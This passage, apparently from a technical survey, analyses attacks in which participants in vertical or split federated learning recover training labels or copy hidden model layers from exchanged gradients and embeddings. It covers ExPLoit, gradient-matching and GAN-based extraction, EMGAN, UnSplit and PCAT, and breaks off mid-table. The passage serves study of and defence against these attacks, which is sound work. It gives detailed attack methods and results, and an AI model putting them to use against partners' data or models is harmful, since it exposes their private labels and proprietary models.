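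Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this in two-party VFL where the passive party had all the features and the active party had only the labels. After ten epochs, the attack recovered 99.5% of the training labels on CIFAR-10 and 94.4% on CIFAR-100. Model completion with four labels per class recovered 61.3% and 15.3%, respectively. Without the second and third terms, the attack's CIFAR-100 result fell to 20.4%, so matching gradients alone is not always enough.

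The attack gets harder as the active party's part of the network grows. When Kariyappa and Qureshi moved some of the convolutional layers to the active party, accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 65.7%. Moving the cut layer may therefore help against this attack too.

ExPLoit sorts records into groups without naming their classes, and its reported accuracy assumes the best match between groups and classes. If the classes differ in size, the attacker can often tell which class each group represents. Otherwise, it needs about one labelled record per class. The attack therefore needs some outside knowledge, but not the dozens of labels that model completion uses.

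### Trying out the possible labels

The label enumeration attack by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, uses the first-round gradient to match class names to clusters of records. Ten clusters can be matched to ten names in 3,628,800 ways, so a faster version handles two clusters at a time. It needs 190 trial models for ten classes, which took about 82 minutes. On handwritten digits, in two-party VFL with a trainable top model, a party with 18 of each image's 28 rows or columns reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the joint model.

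Jiang and colleagues report improvements of 50% to 90% over existing attacks. But they ran model completion without any labelled records, so its predictions could be little better than random guesses.

The gradient only selects one of the $n!$ ways to name the $n$ classes, which provides one bit of information for two classes and about 22 bits for ten. This attack won't help a retailer unless it can already sort its customers into likely payers and likely defaulters, in which case it hardly needs the bank's messages.

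With a trainable top model, the attack also needs the active party to start with positive weights. Suppose the joint model initially predicts 0.5 for everyone. If the bank multiplies the retailer's embedding by 2, the gradient is 1 for a customer who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. If it multiplies by −2, the two gradients swap, just as they would if the labels were swapped. This is a serious restriction because top models usually start with a mixture of positive and negative weights.

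Jiang and colleagues suggest a defence in which the active party secretly swaps the label names during training and swaps them back afterwards. The defence fails if the attacker has a few labelled records, or if one class is much rarer than the other, as with loan defaults.

### When recovered labels amount to a model

A list of which past customers defaulted isn't enough to score a new applicant. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, ExPLoit recovered 94.4% of the training labels while the joint model was still less than 30% accurate on new images, so nobody had a good predictor yet.

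The passive party has to train a predictor on its own features and the recovered labels. If it has all the features, as in the ExPLoit experiments, it can train a complete model and use it without the active party. Kariyappa and Qureshi similarly note that schemes giving the passive party deliberately noisy labels let it own the whole model, so the label owner loses control over how the model is used.

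The retailer has only some of the features, so even with a perfect set of labels it can build only a standalone predictor. Training on true labels also optimizes for accuracy rather than fidelity to the joint model, so the predictor won't necessarily repeat that model's mistakes.

Recovered labels do have one advantage over a copied top model. If the retailer later buys data from a credit bureau, it can combine that data with the labels and train a better model from scratch, without the bank's bottom model.

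## Can returned gradients be used to copy the part of the model a participant never sees?

Model completion gives the retailer a predictor, but it doesn't copy the bank's top model, because the retailer trains its own output head from scratch. But every returned gradient depends on the top model's weights, so a participant could try to recover those weights, or at least imitate the model, from the gradients it collects. Its chances of success depend mainly on how many layers are hidden and whether it can choose the labels.

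### A top model with one layer

Suppose the bank's top model is a single logistic layer. It multiplies the retailer's embedding by weights $w_R$ and the bank's own embedding by weights $w_B$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a default probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$p = \sigma(w_R \cdot h_R + w_B \cdot h_B + b)$$

With cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the total inside $\sigma$ is $p - y$. The derivative of that total with respect to $h_R$ is $w_R$, so the chain rule gives

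$$g_R = (p - y)\, w_R.$$

If $w_R = (2, -1)$, a customer with $p = 0.7$ who defaulted ($y = 1$) produces the gradient $-0.3 \times (2, -1) = (-0.6, 0.3)$. A customer with $p = 0.2$ who repaid ($y = 0$) produces $0.2 \times (2, -1) = (0.4, -0.2)$. In both gradients the first number is −2 times the second, as it is in the weights. The retailer can learn this ratio from a single gradient, whatever the bank's embedding was.

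The gradients don't reveal the scale of the weights. Weights of $(4, -2)$ with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.1 would produce the same two gradients. So would weights of $(-2, 1)$ with the labels swapped and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, but the participant could rule that out if it knew of one customer who had defaulted.

The scale of the bank's weights might also leak over several rounds. With an embedding of $(1, 1)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, an update on the first customer would change weights of $(2, -1)$ to $(2.03, -0.97)$, but weights of $(4, -2)$ to $(4.015, -1.985)$. The ratio between the next gradient's two components would then be −2.09 in the first case and −2.02 in the second. A retailer that knew the bank's learning rate could in principle tell the two cases apart.

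The direction alone lets the retailer compute $w_R \cdot h_R$ up to a constant factor and rank new applicants by how much their purchases add to the risk score. This ranking leaves out what purchases suggest about the bank's columns, so it isn't the best possible standalone predictor. It also doesn't give the retailer a cutoff for approving credit.

The gradients also reveal the training labels, because $p - y$ is negative for defaulters and positive for everyone else, so the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. In *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021), Li, Sun and colleagues found much the same pattern in a deeper network trained with two-party VFL on Criteo's advertising data. They scored records by how closely their gradients aligned with the gradient of one record known to be positive. The score separated the two classes perfectly at every checkpoint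 they plotted from the first 500 training steps.

### Deeper top models

With more layers, the returned gradient becomes

$$g_R = (p - y)\, \nabla_{h_R}\, \ell(h_B, h_R),$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the top model converts into a probability. The fixed weights $w_R$ have given way to a quantity that changes with both companies' embeddings, so one gradient describes the top model only near one customer.

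An attacker who could choose the inputs freely might still piece the whole function together. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved this for a network with one layer of ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each of the $k$ units is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient of $f$ stays constant until some unit switches. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find two nearby points on either side of a switch. The difference between the gradients at these points is $w_i A_i$ for the unit that switched, up to sign. After finding all the units this way, the attacker uses values of $f$ to determine the signs. The method takes on the order of $k \log k$ queries and requires the vectors $A_i$ to be linearly independent. Milli and colleagues left networks with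 another layer as an open question.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that gradients alone can reveal at most one layer, because determining the signs requires predictions. That seems too strong because this network has no constant terms, so $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$, and the attacker can calculate the values of $f$ from the gradients.

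The unknown factor $p - y$ is a bigger obstacle for the retailer. It differs from customer to customer, so subtracting two gradients no longer isolates a single unit. The bank's embedding and the top model's weights also change between queries.

A participant that could choose the labels could remove this factor. In the logistic example, the gradient for the customer with $p = 0.7$ is $(-0.6, 0.3)$ with label 1 and would be $(1.4, -0.7)$ with label 0. Subtracting the first from the second gives the exact weights, $(2, -1)$. The participant could also work out that $p$ is 0.7, because the lengths of the two gradients are in the ratio 3 to 7. A client in split federated learning can choose labels, although a passive party can't.

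### Split federated learning

*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) proposed split federated learning (SFL) for devices, such as medical sensors, that lack the computing power to train a whole network. The clients run the first layers on their own complete records and send the outputs and the labels to a main server. The server runs and updates the remaining layers, then returns gradients, which the clients use to update theirs. A second server averages the clients' layers and sends the average back to them.

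Thapa and colleagues argued that clients could not infer the server's weights, because they see only gradients. Li and colleagues tested this with a client as the attacker. The attacker has the exact weights of the client's layers and knows the architecture of the server's layers, but not their weights. It never receives predictions from the server. Li and colleagues consider this restriction essential because existing extraction attacks worked very well on SFL when the attacker could get predictions.

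Withholding predictions may protect less than they assume. Let $p_c$ be the model's probability for class $c$ on some image, and $g_c$ the gradient when the client sends that image with label $c$. Because the probabilities always sum to one,

$$\sum_c p_c\, g_c = 0.$$

A client could put ten copies of an image in one batch, each with a different label, and solve this equation for the ten probabilities. This would work only if the gradients were otherwise independent and the server processed each record separately. None of the attacks below calculates the probabilities this way, so their results may understate what a client can do.

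### Five attacks on the server's layers

Li and colleagues devised five model extraction attacks. In each, the client keeps its own layers and trains a randomly initialized surrogate for the server's layers.

- *Craft-ME* needs no real data. The client starts from random noise, picks a label, and changes the noise step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. After 20 or 50 steps it has an artificial image that fits the label well, and it trains the surrogate on a collection of these.
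- *GAN-ME* needs no real data either. The client uses the gradients to train a generator, a network that produces an artificial image for any label the client requests. An extra training term discourages near-identical images.
- *GM-ME*, short for gradient matching, needs natural images similar to the training data, though they can come from other classes. The client sends each image with different labels and adjusts the surrogate until it produces the same gradients as the server.
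- *Train-ME* needs some of the real training data. The client simply trains the surrogate on these labelled images and makes no use of the server's gradients.
- *SoftTrain-ME* needs the same data as well as gradients. The client sends each image with every possible label. If the gradient for a wrong label resembles the gradient for the right one, the client gives that wrong class a little weight in the image's training label.

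GM-ME minimises the squared difference between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GM} = \big\lVert \nabla_x L(S(C(x)), y) - \nabla_x L(V(C(x)), y) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $C$ is the client's part of the network, $V$ is the server's part, and $S$ is the surrogate.

### Frozen and changing models

The main SFL experiments used CIFAR-10 and VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier whose original accuracy was 91.89%. Li and colleagues varied how many layers were on the server. They attacked both a pre-trained model with frozen weights, as in some fine-tuning, and a model still in training. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy.

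| Attack | Frozen, 2 server layers | Frozen, 5 | Frozen, 8 | Changing, 2 server layers | Changing, 5 | Changing, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 86.0% | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| GAN-ME | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% | 86.0% | 40.0% | 17.5% |
| GM-ME | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% | 53.1% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Train-ME | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 78.6% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% | 90.3% | 87.0% | 56.8% |
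| Training the whole network alone | 49.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The methods in the last three rows use 1,000 training images against the frozen model and 5,000 against the changing one, so their results in the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. The extra images are why Train-ME appears to do better against a changing model with eight server layers than against a frozen one.

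Gradients were enough to copy two frozen layers almost perfectly. GM-ME's surrogate gave the same answer as the original on 99.87% of test images, even though the client had no CIFAR-10 training images. With five frozen layers, the three attacks without training data reached 80% to 85% accuracy. With eight, GM-ME's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A changing model was much harder to copy. With five changing layers, the paper's results table gives accuracies of 35.6% for Craft-ME and 40.0% for GAN-ME, two attacks that use no training data. The paper's text gives around 86% for such attacks on five layers, but the table lists that figure for two layers. The table's five-layer figures are more credible because *EMGAN*, a later paper by Li, Chen and colleagues on a stronger attack, reports 45.5% for GAN-ME with the same number of server layers.

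The attacks work less well because gradients from different epochs come from different versions of the model. An artificial image that fits its label at epoch 160 may no longer fit it at epoch 200. GAN-ME does somewhat better because its generator can adapt during training. GM-ME got meaningful results only when the client kept just the gradients from the last few training steps. The attacks also lowered the accuracy of the model being copied by two to three percentage points, because the client sent the server noise or wrong labels.

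The abstract's main result, over 90% accuracy with five server layers, comes from Train-ME, which doesn't query the gradients. SoftTrain-ME, which adds gradients to the same data, was at most one percentage point better when the model was frozen and up to 22 points worse when it was changing. So with five or more server layers, most of the success came from the client's own layers and its labelled images.

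With five server layers, Train-ME gave the client a model that was 41 points more accurate than a whole network trained alone on the same 1,000 images, and 17 points more accurate with 5,000 images. With eight server layers, the gains were 21 points with 1,000 images and 6 points with 5,000. These figures probably overestimate how much the client gained by taking part because, as in Fu and colleagues' comparison, the network trained alone started from random weights.

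Li and colleagues also tried several settings for each attack and reported the best result. An attacker without labelled test images couldn't tell which of its surrogates was best.

GM-ME also depends on the attacker knowing the server's architecture. With five frozen layers and fewer queries, its accuracy was 65.8% when the surrogate had the same architecture as the server's model, but between 11% and 18% when the surrogate was slightly longer, shorter, wider or thinner. Train-ME stayed above 90% in all these cases. GM-ME was also slower, taking 93 minutes with eight server layers, compared with five minutes for Train-ME.

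### Other datasets and networks

The attacks did worse on CIFAR-100, where the original VGG-11 had an accuracy of 68.6%. In SFL with two frozen server layers, GM-ME still made a near-perfect copy, with 68.8% accuracy. With five frozen layers, its accuracy fell to 1.3%, about the same as guessing, and Craft-ME's fell from 66.4% to 15.4%. When the server had two layers that were not frozen, the best attack without training data was GAN-ME, at 49.4%. Even with 1,000 training images, Train-ME was more than 20 points below the original when the server had five layers.

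Li and colleagues ran Train-ME on MobileNetV2 with 2% and 20% of the training images from ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. They report a 10-point gap with just two of the network's blocks on the server. On CIFAR-10, Train-ME was much less effective against ResNet-20 than against VGG-11, although the server had a similar share of each network.

The number of hidden layers doesn't fully explain GM-ME's accuracy, however. On CIFAR-10, it reached 91.9% against five frozen blocks of MobileNetV2, whose original accuracy was 93.8%, but only 80.3% against five layers of VGG-11.

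The best evidence that gradients can help beyond what training data alone provides comes from a test on handwritten characters in 62 classes. With five frozen server layers, SoftTrain-ME was 74.5% accurate and Train-ME 67.7%, compared with 74.6% for the original model. Part of the gap between SoftTrain-ME and Train-ME may come from how the images were processed. Li and colleagues describe rotating and flipping the training images for Train-ME, and switching this off for soft labels. If they did the same here, Train-ME was trained on mirror-image characters and SoftTrain-ME was not.

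Li and colleagues report that Train-ME was 88.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 when the client had images from only five of the ten classes. A surrogate trained without the other five labels should be at most about 50% accurate, so the client probably had more data than the description suggests.

### What a passive party could still do

Yu and colleagues include several of these attacks in their survey of VFL, treating the active party as the server. But an SFL client chooses both the label and everything that goes into the hidden layers, while a passive party in VFL supplies only its own embedding. The active party supplies the true label, often adds its own embedding, and picks each batch, so the retailer can't send the same customer again with a different label.

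This rules out SoftTrain-ME, which needs gradients for wrong labels. Craft-ME and GAN-ME don't work in their original form either. A malicious retailer could replace a customer's real embedding and use the returned gradients to lower that customer's loss, but it wouldn't know which label the new embedding fits or how much the bank's embedding contributed to the result.

Train-ME can also be used in VFL, because it needs only the participant's own layers and some labelled records. In that setting it is essentially model completion, and Li and colleagues note its similarity to the work of Fu and colleagues. The high accuracies reported for SFL don't apply to VFL, because the SFL clients had whole images rather than only some of the features.

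GM-ME needs a substitute for the labels that a passive party can't see. One approach is to test every possible label, as in *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021). The attacker sets up a randomly initialized copy of the layer it can't see, calculates the gradient for each label, and keeps the label whose gradient is closest to the real one. It can then train its copy on the recovered labels. The attack recovered labels perfectly in split learning when only the output layer was hidden.

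But the published formula compares gradients with respect to the hidden layer's weights, which an active party in VFL would not share. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested a version that uses only the gradients with respect to the embeddings, in two-party VFL with a two-layer top model. This version recovered 11.0% of CIFAR-10 labels, about as many as guessing would.

Their own attack, ExPLoit, is the closest working counterpart to GM-ME, since it fits a surrogate top model and the unknown labels together. It also becomes less accurate when the top model changes. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 30.7% of the training labels from the first epoch's gradients and 94.4% from the tenth's, when the top model was changing more slowly. It probably tolerates change better than GM-ME because it only has to find the right label for each record, which can be done with a rough imitation of the top model.

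ExPLoit doesn't require the attacker to know the top model's architecture, and it produces a surrogate top model as a by-product. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured how many labels the attack recovered, but not how often the surrogate agrees with the real top model on new records, so it is unknown how good a copy the surrogate is.

When the active party has no features, as in these experiments, a malicious passive party could in theory do more by sending the same embedding for every record in a batch. The returned gradients would then differ only because of the labels. With two classes, the passive party would receive two distinct gradients, such as $(-0.6, 0.3)$ and $(1.4, -0.7)$. It could use them to group the records by label, and subtracting one from the other would give the exact gradient of the top model's score at that embedding, up to its sign. This is the same advantage that an SFL client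 has when it chooses its labels. But the active party could easily notice a batch of identical embeddings.

This trick fails if the bank adds its own embedding, because customers with the same label then have different probabilities. With a deeper top model, their gradients also point in different directions. To copy such a top model, the retailer would have to estimate the bank's embedding for each customer as well as the hidden weights.

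*Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning* proposes PASTA, a related attack that aims to reconstruct the active party's data rather than its model. The passive party first makes a rough guess at the missing data from correlations between features, then builds a shadow model that imitates the gradients the passive party receives. If, for example, purchases correlate only weakly with bank balances, the first guess will be poor, and any copy of the top model that relies on it will presumably be poor too.

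## How many training rounds does extraction take?

No published study seems to have measured how well a passive party in VFL can copy the joint model after each training round. The closest measurements come from split federated learning (SFL), where researchers usually count epochs or gradient queries, and from VFL attacks that recover labels rather than a model.

### Rounds, epochs and queries

Suppose the bank and the retailer share 50,000 customers and train in batches of 250. An epoch then takes 200 rounds. If the bank returns a gradient for each customer in the batch, the retailer makes 250 gradient queries per round, so 100,000 queries take 400 rounds, or two epochs.

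Those 100,000 gradients cover only 50,000 customers, because ordinary training goes through the same records in every epoch. An SFL client that makes up its own inputs can send 100,000 different ones. In their first SFL study, Li and colleagues tried budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, which would be 4, 40 and 400 rounds at this batch size. Their gradient-matching attack on five frozen server layers lost about 15 points of accuracy when it had fewer queries than in the main test. A retailer that trained for the same number of rounds would not have the same information, because it doesn't choose the customers or the labels.

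The conversion also fails if the bank doesn't return a gradient for each customer. Jiang and colleagues point out that some VFL protocols give the passive party only one gradient for the whole batch. The retailer would then need 100,000 rounds, or 500 epochs, to collect 100,000 gradients. The simple form of reading labels directly from the gradients no longer works, but model completion still does because it needs only the trained bottom model. The number of rounds needed also changes if the bank withholds some gradients as a defence.

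The word "round" can mislead because it may refer to training on the attacker's own computer. Jiang and colleagues include a number of training rounds in the cost formula for their label enumeration attack, but most of these are local, and the attack uses only one exchange with the active party.

### The moving-target problem

The bank's top model changes after every batch, so the same input produces different gradients at different times. For example, with a one-number embedding and a single-layer top model, the gradient returned for a customer who defaulted is $(p - 1)\,w$. The figures below are invented.

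| Stage of training | Hidden weight $w$ | Predicted default probability $p$ | Returned gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Late | 3 | 0.98 | −0.06 |

The early and late gradients are almost equal, even though the weight has grown thirtyfold. A surrogate with one fixed weight can't reproduce all three gradients, and two of them come from earlier versions of the model that the bank no longer uses.

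*EMGAN*, a later study of SFL by Li and colleagues, reports the same effect in an image classifier. The mean and spread of the gradients for a fixed input both changed drastically over 200 epochs.

A gradient-matching attacker does better once the model has settled. The clearest evidence from VFL is Kariyappa and Qureshi's ExPLoit attack, which recovered about three times as many CIFAR-100 labels from the tenth epoch's gradients as from the first's. The attacker had one gradient for each of the 50,000 training images in both cases, so the difference came from the timing, not the number of queries. With batches of 250, the tenth epoch would begin after 1,800 rounds.

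Waiting also has a disadvantage. Once the model fits a record well, $p - y$ and the gradient are both close to zero, so noise or rounding can hide the gradient more easily.

For some attacks, only the early rounds are useful. Yu and colleagues describe an attack by Hu and co-workers on vertical logistic regression, in which the passive party receives a gradient for its own weights. This gradient is a weighted sum of the feature rows in the batch. If the retailer has at least as many columns as the batch has customers, it can solve for the weight on each row, whose sign reveals the customer's label. A malicious retailer with too few columns can add dummy ones. The attack works when the model starts with small weights, and Hu and co-workers derived the number of training iterations for which it remains valid.

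The time limit probably comes from a shortcut that encrypted protocols often use. They replace the logistic function with a straight line, which turns a score of $z$ into a "probability" of $0.5 + z/4$. A defaulter with a score of 3 then gets 1.25, and subtracting the label of 1 leaves +0.25, so the defaulter looks like a customer who repaid. The real logistic function never goes above 1, so it wouldn't cause this error. Hu and co-workers' result is the number of VFL iterations for which the labels stay exposed, not the number needed to copy a model.

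An attacker that receives predictions instead of gradients can follow a changing model more directly. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) describes AdaMSA, an attack by the server in a setting where clients share their models' class scores on public data. In each iteration, the server trains its copy of a client's model to imitate target scores, which it designs using the client's outputs from earlier iterations. The first rounds can be difficult because the predictions may come from a model that has hardly learned anything. A passive party in VFL usually can't use this method during training because it doesn't see the joint model's predictions.

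### EMGAN

The earlier SFL attacks began training their surrogate only after the original model had finished. EMGAN, short for Early-Mix-GAN, starts in the first epoch. The attacker is a client with the same knowledge of the network as in those attacks. It sets up a surrogate for the server's layers and ten generators of the kind used in GAN-ME. At every training step, it does the following:

1. It picks the next generator in rotation and produces a set of images with chosen labels. A single generator tends to produce nearly identical images for each class, and ten differently initialised ones give more variety.
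2. It overlays each generated image with a fainter copy of another image. If the attacker has real training images, it uses those, and otherwise it uses more generated ones.
3. It trains the surrogate on the mixed images, together with its real images if it has any, or unmixed generated ones if not.
4. It sends the same batch to the server and uses the returned gradients to adjust the generator, so that the server's model recognises the mixed images more easily.

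With real images, the mixing formula is

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \mathrm{clip}(x_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\, x_{\text{real}},\, -1,\, 1),$$

where clip cuts off pixel values outside the range from −1 to 1. The attacker draws $\alpha$ at random between 0.4 and 0.6, or between 0.6 and 0.8 if it has no real images. The mixed image keeps the label of the generated one. Ordinary blending produced images that the server's model classified with low confidence, and training on such images would teach the surrogate the wrong boundaries between classes. EMGAN avoids much of this by sending the mixtures to the server and letting the gradients correct the generator.

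The surrogate learns from labelled images and doesn't have to reproduce old gradients. An image that looks like a ship is still useful after the server's weights have changed, which is probably why EMGAN tolerates these changes much better than gradient matching does.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, five server layers, and one attacker among five clients. Training lasted 200 epochs. With 50 training images, the surrogate was 83.65% accurate, compared with 90.06% for the original. With no training images, the surrogate was 81.25% accurate, compared with 89.18% for the original trained alongside that attack. Li and colleagues describe the second gap as 11%, but these figures give about eight points. They report accuracy at the end of training instead of the best accuracy reached. This is fairer because the attacker has no test set to show when accuracy peaks.

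For the attacker without images, starting early helped most, raising accuracy from 45.45% to 74.06%. Using ten generators added 1.4 points, and mixing added another 5.8.

When an attacker has images, how much the gradient queries help depends on the number of images. The table compares EMGAN with Train-ME, which needs no gradient queries.

| Training images | Train-ME | Train-ME with an early start | EMGAN |
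|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.71% | 76.34% | 83.65% |
| 100 | 80.78% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| 200 | 83.35% | 84.56% | 85.85% |

With 50 labelled images, the generators and mixing added about seven points to what an early start achieved alone. With 200, they added 1.3 points, so the extra 150 images made most of the gradient queries unnecessary.

Two hundred epochs can also mean a lot of queries. The four honest clients had about 12,500 images each. Assuming batches of 100, one pass over a client's images takes 125 rounds, so 200 epochs would take 25,000. An attacker that sent a full batch every round would make 2.5 million queries, 25 times the largest query budget in the earlier study.

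### Starting late

Surrogates that began training at epoch 50, 100 or 150 gained accuracy quickly at first but levelled off below a surrogate trained from the beginning. Li and colleagues suggest that images from the early epochs are easier to learn from and prepare the surrogate for harder ones.

The test doesn't isolate that effect. A surrogate that starts at epoch 150 has only 50 epochs to learn. The attacker also cut the surrogate's learning rate to a fifth of its previous value at epochs 60, 120 and 160. If the delayed runs kept this schedule, the surrogate that started at epoch 150 began with a learning rate 25 times smaller than the one that started at the beginning. A small learning rate could by itself make accuracy level off early. Separating the explanations would require giving the late starters the same number of training steps and restarting the learning rate schedule.

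With an early start, changing gradients took longer than consistent ones to produce a copy, but the final copy was better. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images that a changing model produces. Changing models aren't easier to copy in general, since even the older GAN-ME did better against five frozen layers than EMGAN did against five changing ones.

### More clients and uneven data

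Li and colleagues also ran EMGAN with 10, 20 and 50 clients. Only some of the clients took part in each epoch, so they lengthened training to 400, 800 and 2,000 epochs, respectively, so that the attacker would take part in about 200. With 50 training images, the surrogate's accuracy rose from 83.65% with five clients to about 88% in all three larger groups. Without images, accuracy fell to 79.37% with 10 clients, then rose to 85.03% with 20 and 87.66% with 50.

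Li and colleagues suspect that longer gaps between the attacker's turns help because the server's model changes more in between. To check this, they had all ten clients take part in every epoch and halved the number of epochs to 200, so the attacker participated just as often but without gaps. Its accuracy fell by 2.5 points without images and by almost ten points with 50 images. (They mention only a drop of 3%.) The result supports their explanation, but it comes from only one comparison.

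If an epoch is one pass over a client's own images, the attacker in the 50-client group also made far fewer queries than the attacker in the five-client group. Each honest client had about 1,000 images instead of 12,500, so 200 epochs of participation would involve about a twelfth as many queries, yet the copy was better. The same number of epochs can therefore mean very different numbers of queries, and more queries don't necessarily produce a better copy.

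In the experiments so far, every client had images from all ten classes. The next table shows the results when each client had images from only some of the classes. The original model's accuracy differs between the two attacks because that model is trained partly on the attacker's images.

| Classes per client | Original, attacker with 50 images | Surrogate, 50 images | Original, attacker without images | Surrogate, no images |
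|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.66% | 19.49% | 63.25% | 65.47% |
| 4 | 84.77% | 36.17% | 77.11% | 68.89% |
| 6 | 86.22% | 51.92% | 80.54% | 73.03% |
| 8 | 87.63% | 69.64% | 85.31% | 78.14% |
| 10 | 90.06% | 83.65% | 89.18% | 81.25% |

With two classes per client, an attacker that had real images did far worse than one that had none, probably because EMGAN takes its labels from the real images when it has them. A surrogate trained on only two of the ten classes can't be more than 20% accurate, and this one reached 19.49%. The results for four, six and eight classes are also slightly below their limits of 40%, 60% and 80%. An attacker without images requests all ten classes from its generators, so this limit doesn't apply. An attacker with images from only a few classes could do the same by ignoring them.

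The surrogate made without images was slightly more accurate than the original model in the two-class case. But the original was seven points less accurate than when the attacker had real images, a drop that the server's owner might notice.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that EMGAN becomes weaker with more classes or more server layers, so its figure of 200 epochs does not generalize even within SFL.

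### What the VFL evidence says about rounds

A passive party can't run EMGAN in this form, because it doesn't choose the labels. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that the earlier SFL attacks rely on assumptions, including free gradient queries on any labelled input, that may not be practical in common VFL settings.

For label recovery, the number of rounds sometimes follows from how the attack works. If the active party has no trainable top model and returns a gradient for each record, the passive party can read every training label after one epoch, which is 200 rounds in the example with 50,000 customers. The label enumeration attack by Jiang and colleagues needs only the first round if the attacker can already sort the records into the right groups.

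A predictor trained on recovered labels learns to predict those labels rather than the joint model's outputs, so these counts are weak evidence of how soon a participant could achieve high fidelity.

For model completion, the number of rounds needed depends on how quickly the bottom model becomes useful. Fu and colleagues carried out the attack after VFL training, so their main results apply to a party that stayed until the end. Neural networks often improve fastest in the first epochs, so a retailer that left halfway through might already have most of the benefit. Plotting the accuracy of completed bottom models saved at different epochs would settle this and would be easy to do.

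Peng and colleagues describe a different method, in which a party that sees consistent outputs across queries trains a surrogate on them. Outputs stay consistent only once the model has stopped changing, so this method fits prediction queries after training better than training rounds. Peng and colleagues don't estimate how many queries it would take, and no VFL study under the name "partial model stealing" appears to give an estimate either.

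A useful test would give the passive party a realistic set of columns and measure its surrogate's accuracy and fidelity on new records after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds. It would compare these scores with those of a model that the party trained alone with the same labels. It would also have to separate the effect of the number of gradients from the effect of their timing, because Kariyappa and Qureshi's results show that the same number can be much more useful for extraction in a later epoch. Without such measurements, a bank that wanted to end a partnership before its partner had learned too much would not know how many rounds were safe.

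## Can the active party copy the other participants' models?

The bank can copy the retailer's model more easily than the retailer can copy the bank's. The bank already has the labels and the top model, and for every shared customer it receives an embedding that is a direct output of the retailer's bottom model. The retailer receives only gradients. If the bank copied the retailer's bottom model, it would have a full copy of the joint model.

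The bank lacks the retailer's inputs. Suppose the retailer's bottom model computes a one-number embedding, $h = 2 \times \text{groceries} + 3 \times \text{travel}$. If the bank knew that one customer spent 1 on groceries and 0 on travel, and another spent 1 on each, it could work out both weights from their embeddings of 2 and 5. Without spending data, countless combinations of weights and purchases would produce the same embeddings.

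Researchers have found several ways around this problem. They tested UnSplit and PCAT, described next, in split learning, where the client holds whole images and the server acts as the active party. The later attacks, including VENOM, were tested in VFL itself.

### UnSplit: guessing the inputs and the weights

In UnSplit, by Erdoğan and colleagues, the server knows the architecture of the client's layers but has no data of its own. It sets up a surrogate $\tilde{G}$ with random weights $\tilde{\theta}$, and looks for weights and an input $\tilde{x}$ that together reproduce an embedding $h$ it has received:

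$$\min_{\tilde{x},\, \tilde{\theta}} \; \mathrm{MSE}\big(\tilde{G}(\tilde{x}; \tilde{\theta}),\, h\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{x})$$

MSE is the mean squared error. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth images. Adjusting the image and the weights together often worked badly, so the attacker adjusts the image for a while with the weights fixed, then the weights with the image fixed, and repeats.

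The table shows the accuracy of the copies on new images. Each attack used a set of ten images, and the results are averages over five sets.

| Client's layers | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 88% | 71% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

These layer counts probably include steps with no weights to learn. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) quotes the three-layer and six-layer results for digits as results for one and two layers, where each layer is a convolution followed by an activation and pooling. If that is right, the sharp drop at four layers comes from adding a second set of trainable weights. Erdoğan and colleagues don't report how accurate the server's layers are when the client's layers are random. That would help because a single convolution may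 not need much copying.

On purchase data, UnSplit could also confuse one column with another. Suppose the real model gives groceries a weight of 2 and travel a weight of 3. A surrogate could swap these weights and reconstruct every customer with the two amounts swapped. It would match all the embeddings, but for a new applicant who spent 1 on groceries and 4 on travel it would output 11 instead of 14. With images, a convolution limits this mix-up because it treats pixels according to their position, and the smoothness term also helps. Neither helps with a table of purchases, so the bank would need at least some real records to tell the columns apart.

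### PCAT: training a replacement for the client

PCAT, short for pseudo-client attack, doesn't require the server to know the client's architecture, or even to use its embeddings. The server needs a small set of labelled inputs for the same task. It trains a surrogate client, $\tilde{G}$, to produce embeddings that its own model can classify correctly:

$$\min_{\tilde{\theta}} \; L\big(F_n(\tilde{G}(x_i; \tilde{\theta})),\, y_i\big)$$

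$F_n$ is the server's model after $n$ training steps. At each step, the server picks inputs with the same labels as the client's current batch and runs them through the surrogate and $F_n$. It uses the resulting gradients to update only the surrogate. The server trains its own model only with the real client, so the client sees an ordinary training process.

Gao and Zhang also tried a simpler version that trains the surrogate after the joint model is finished. In the results below, the client had what Gao and Zhang count as the first two layers, and the server's images came from the client's training set.

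| Dataset | Server's images per class | Original model | Server training alone | PCAT after training | PCAT during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
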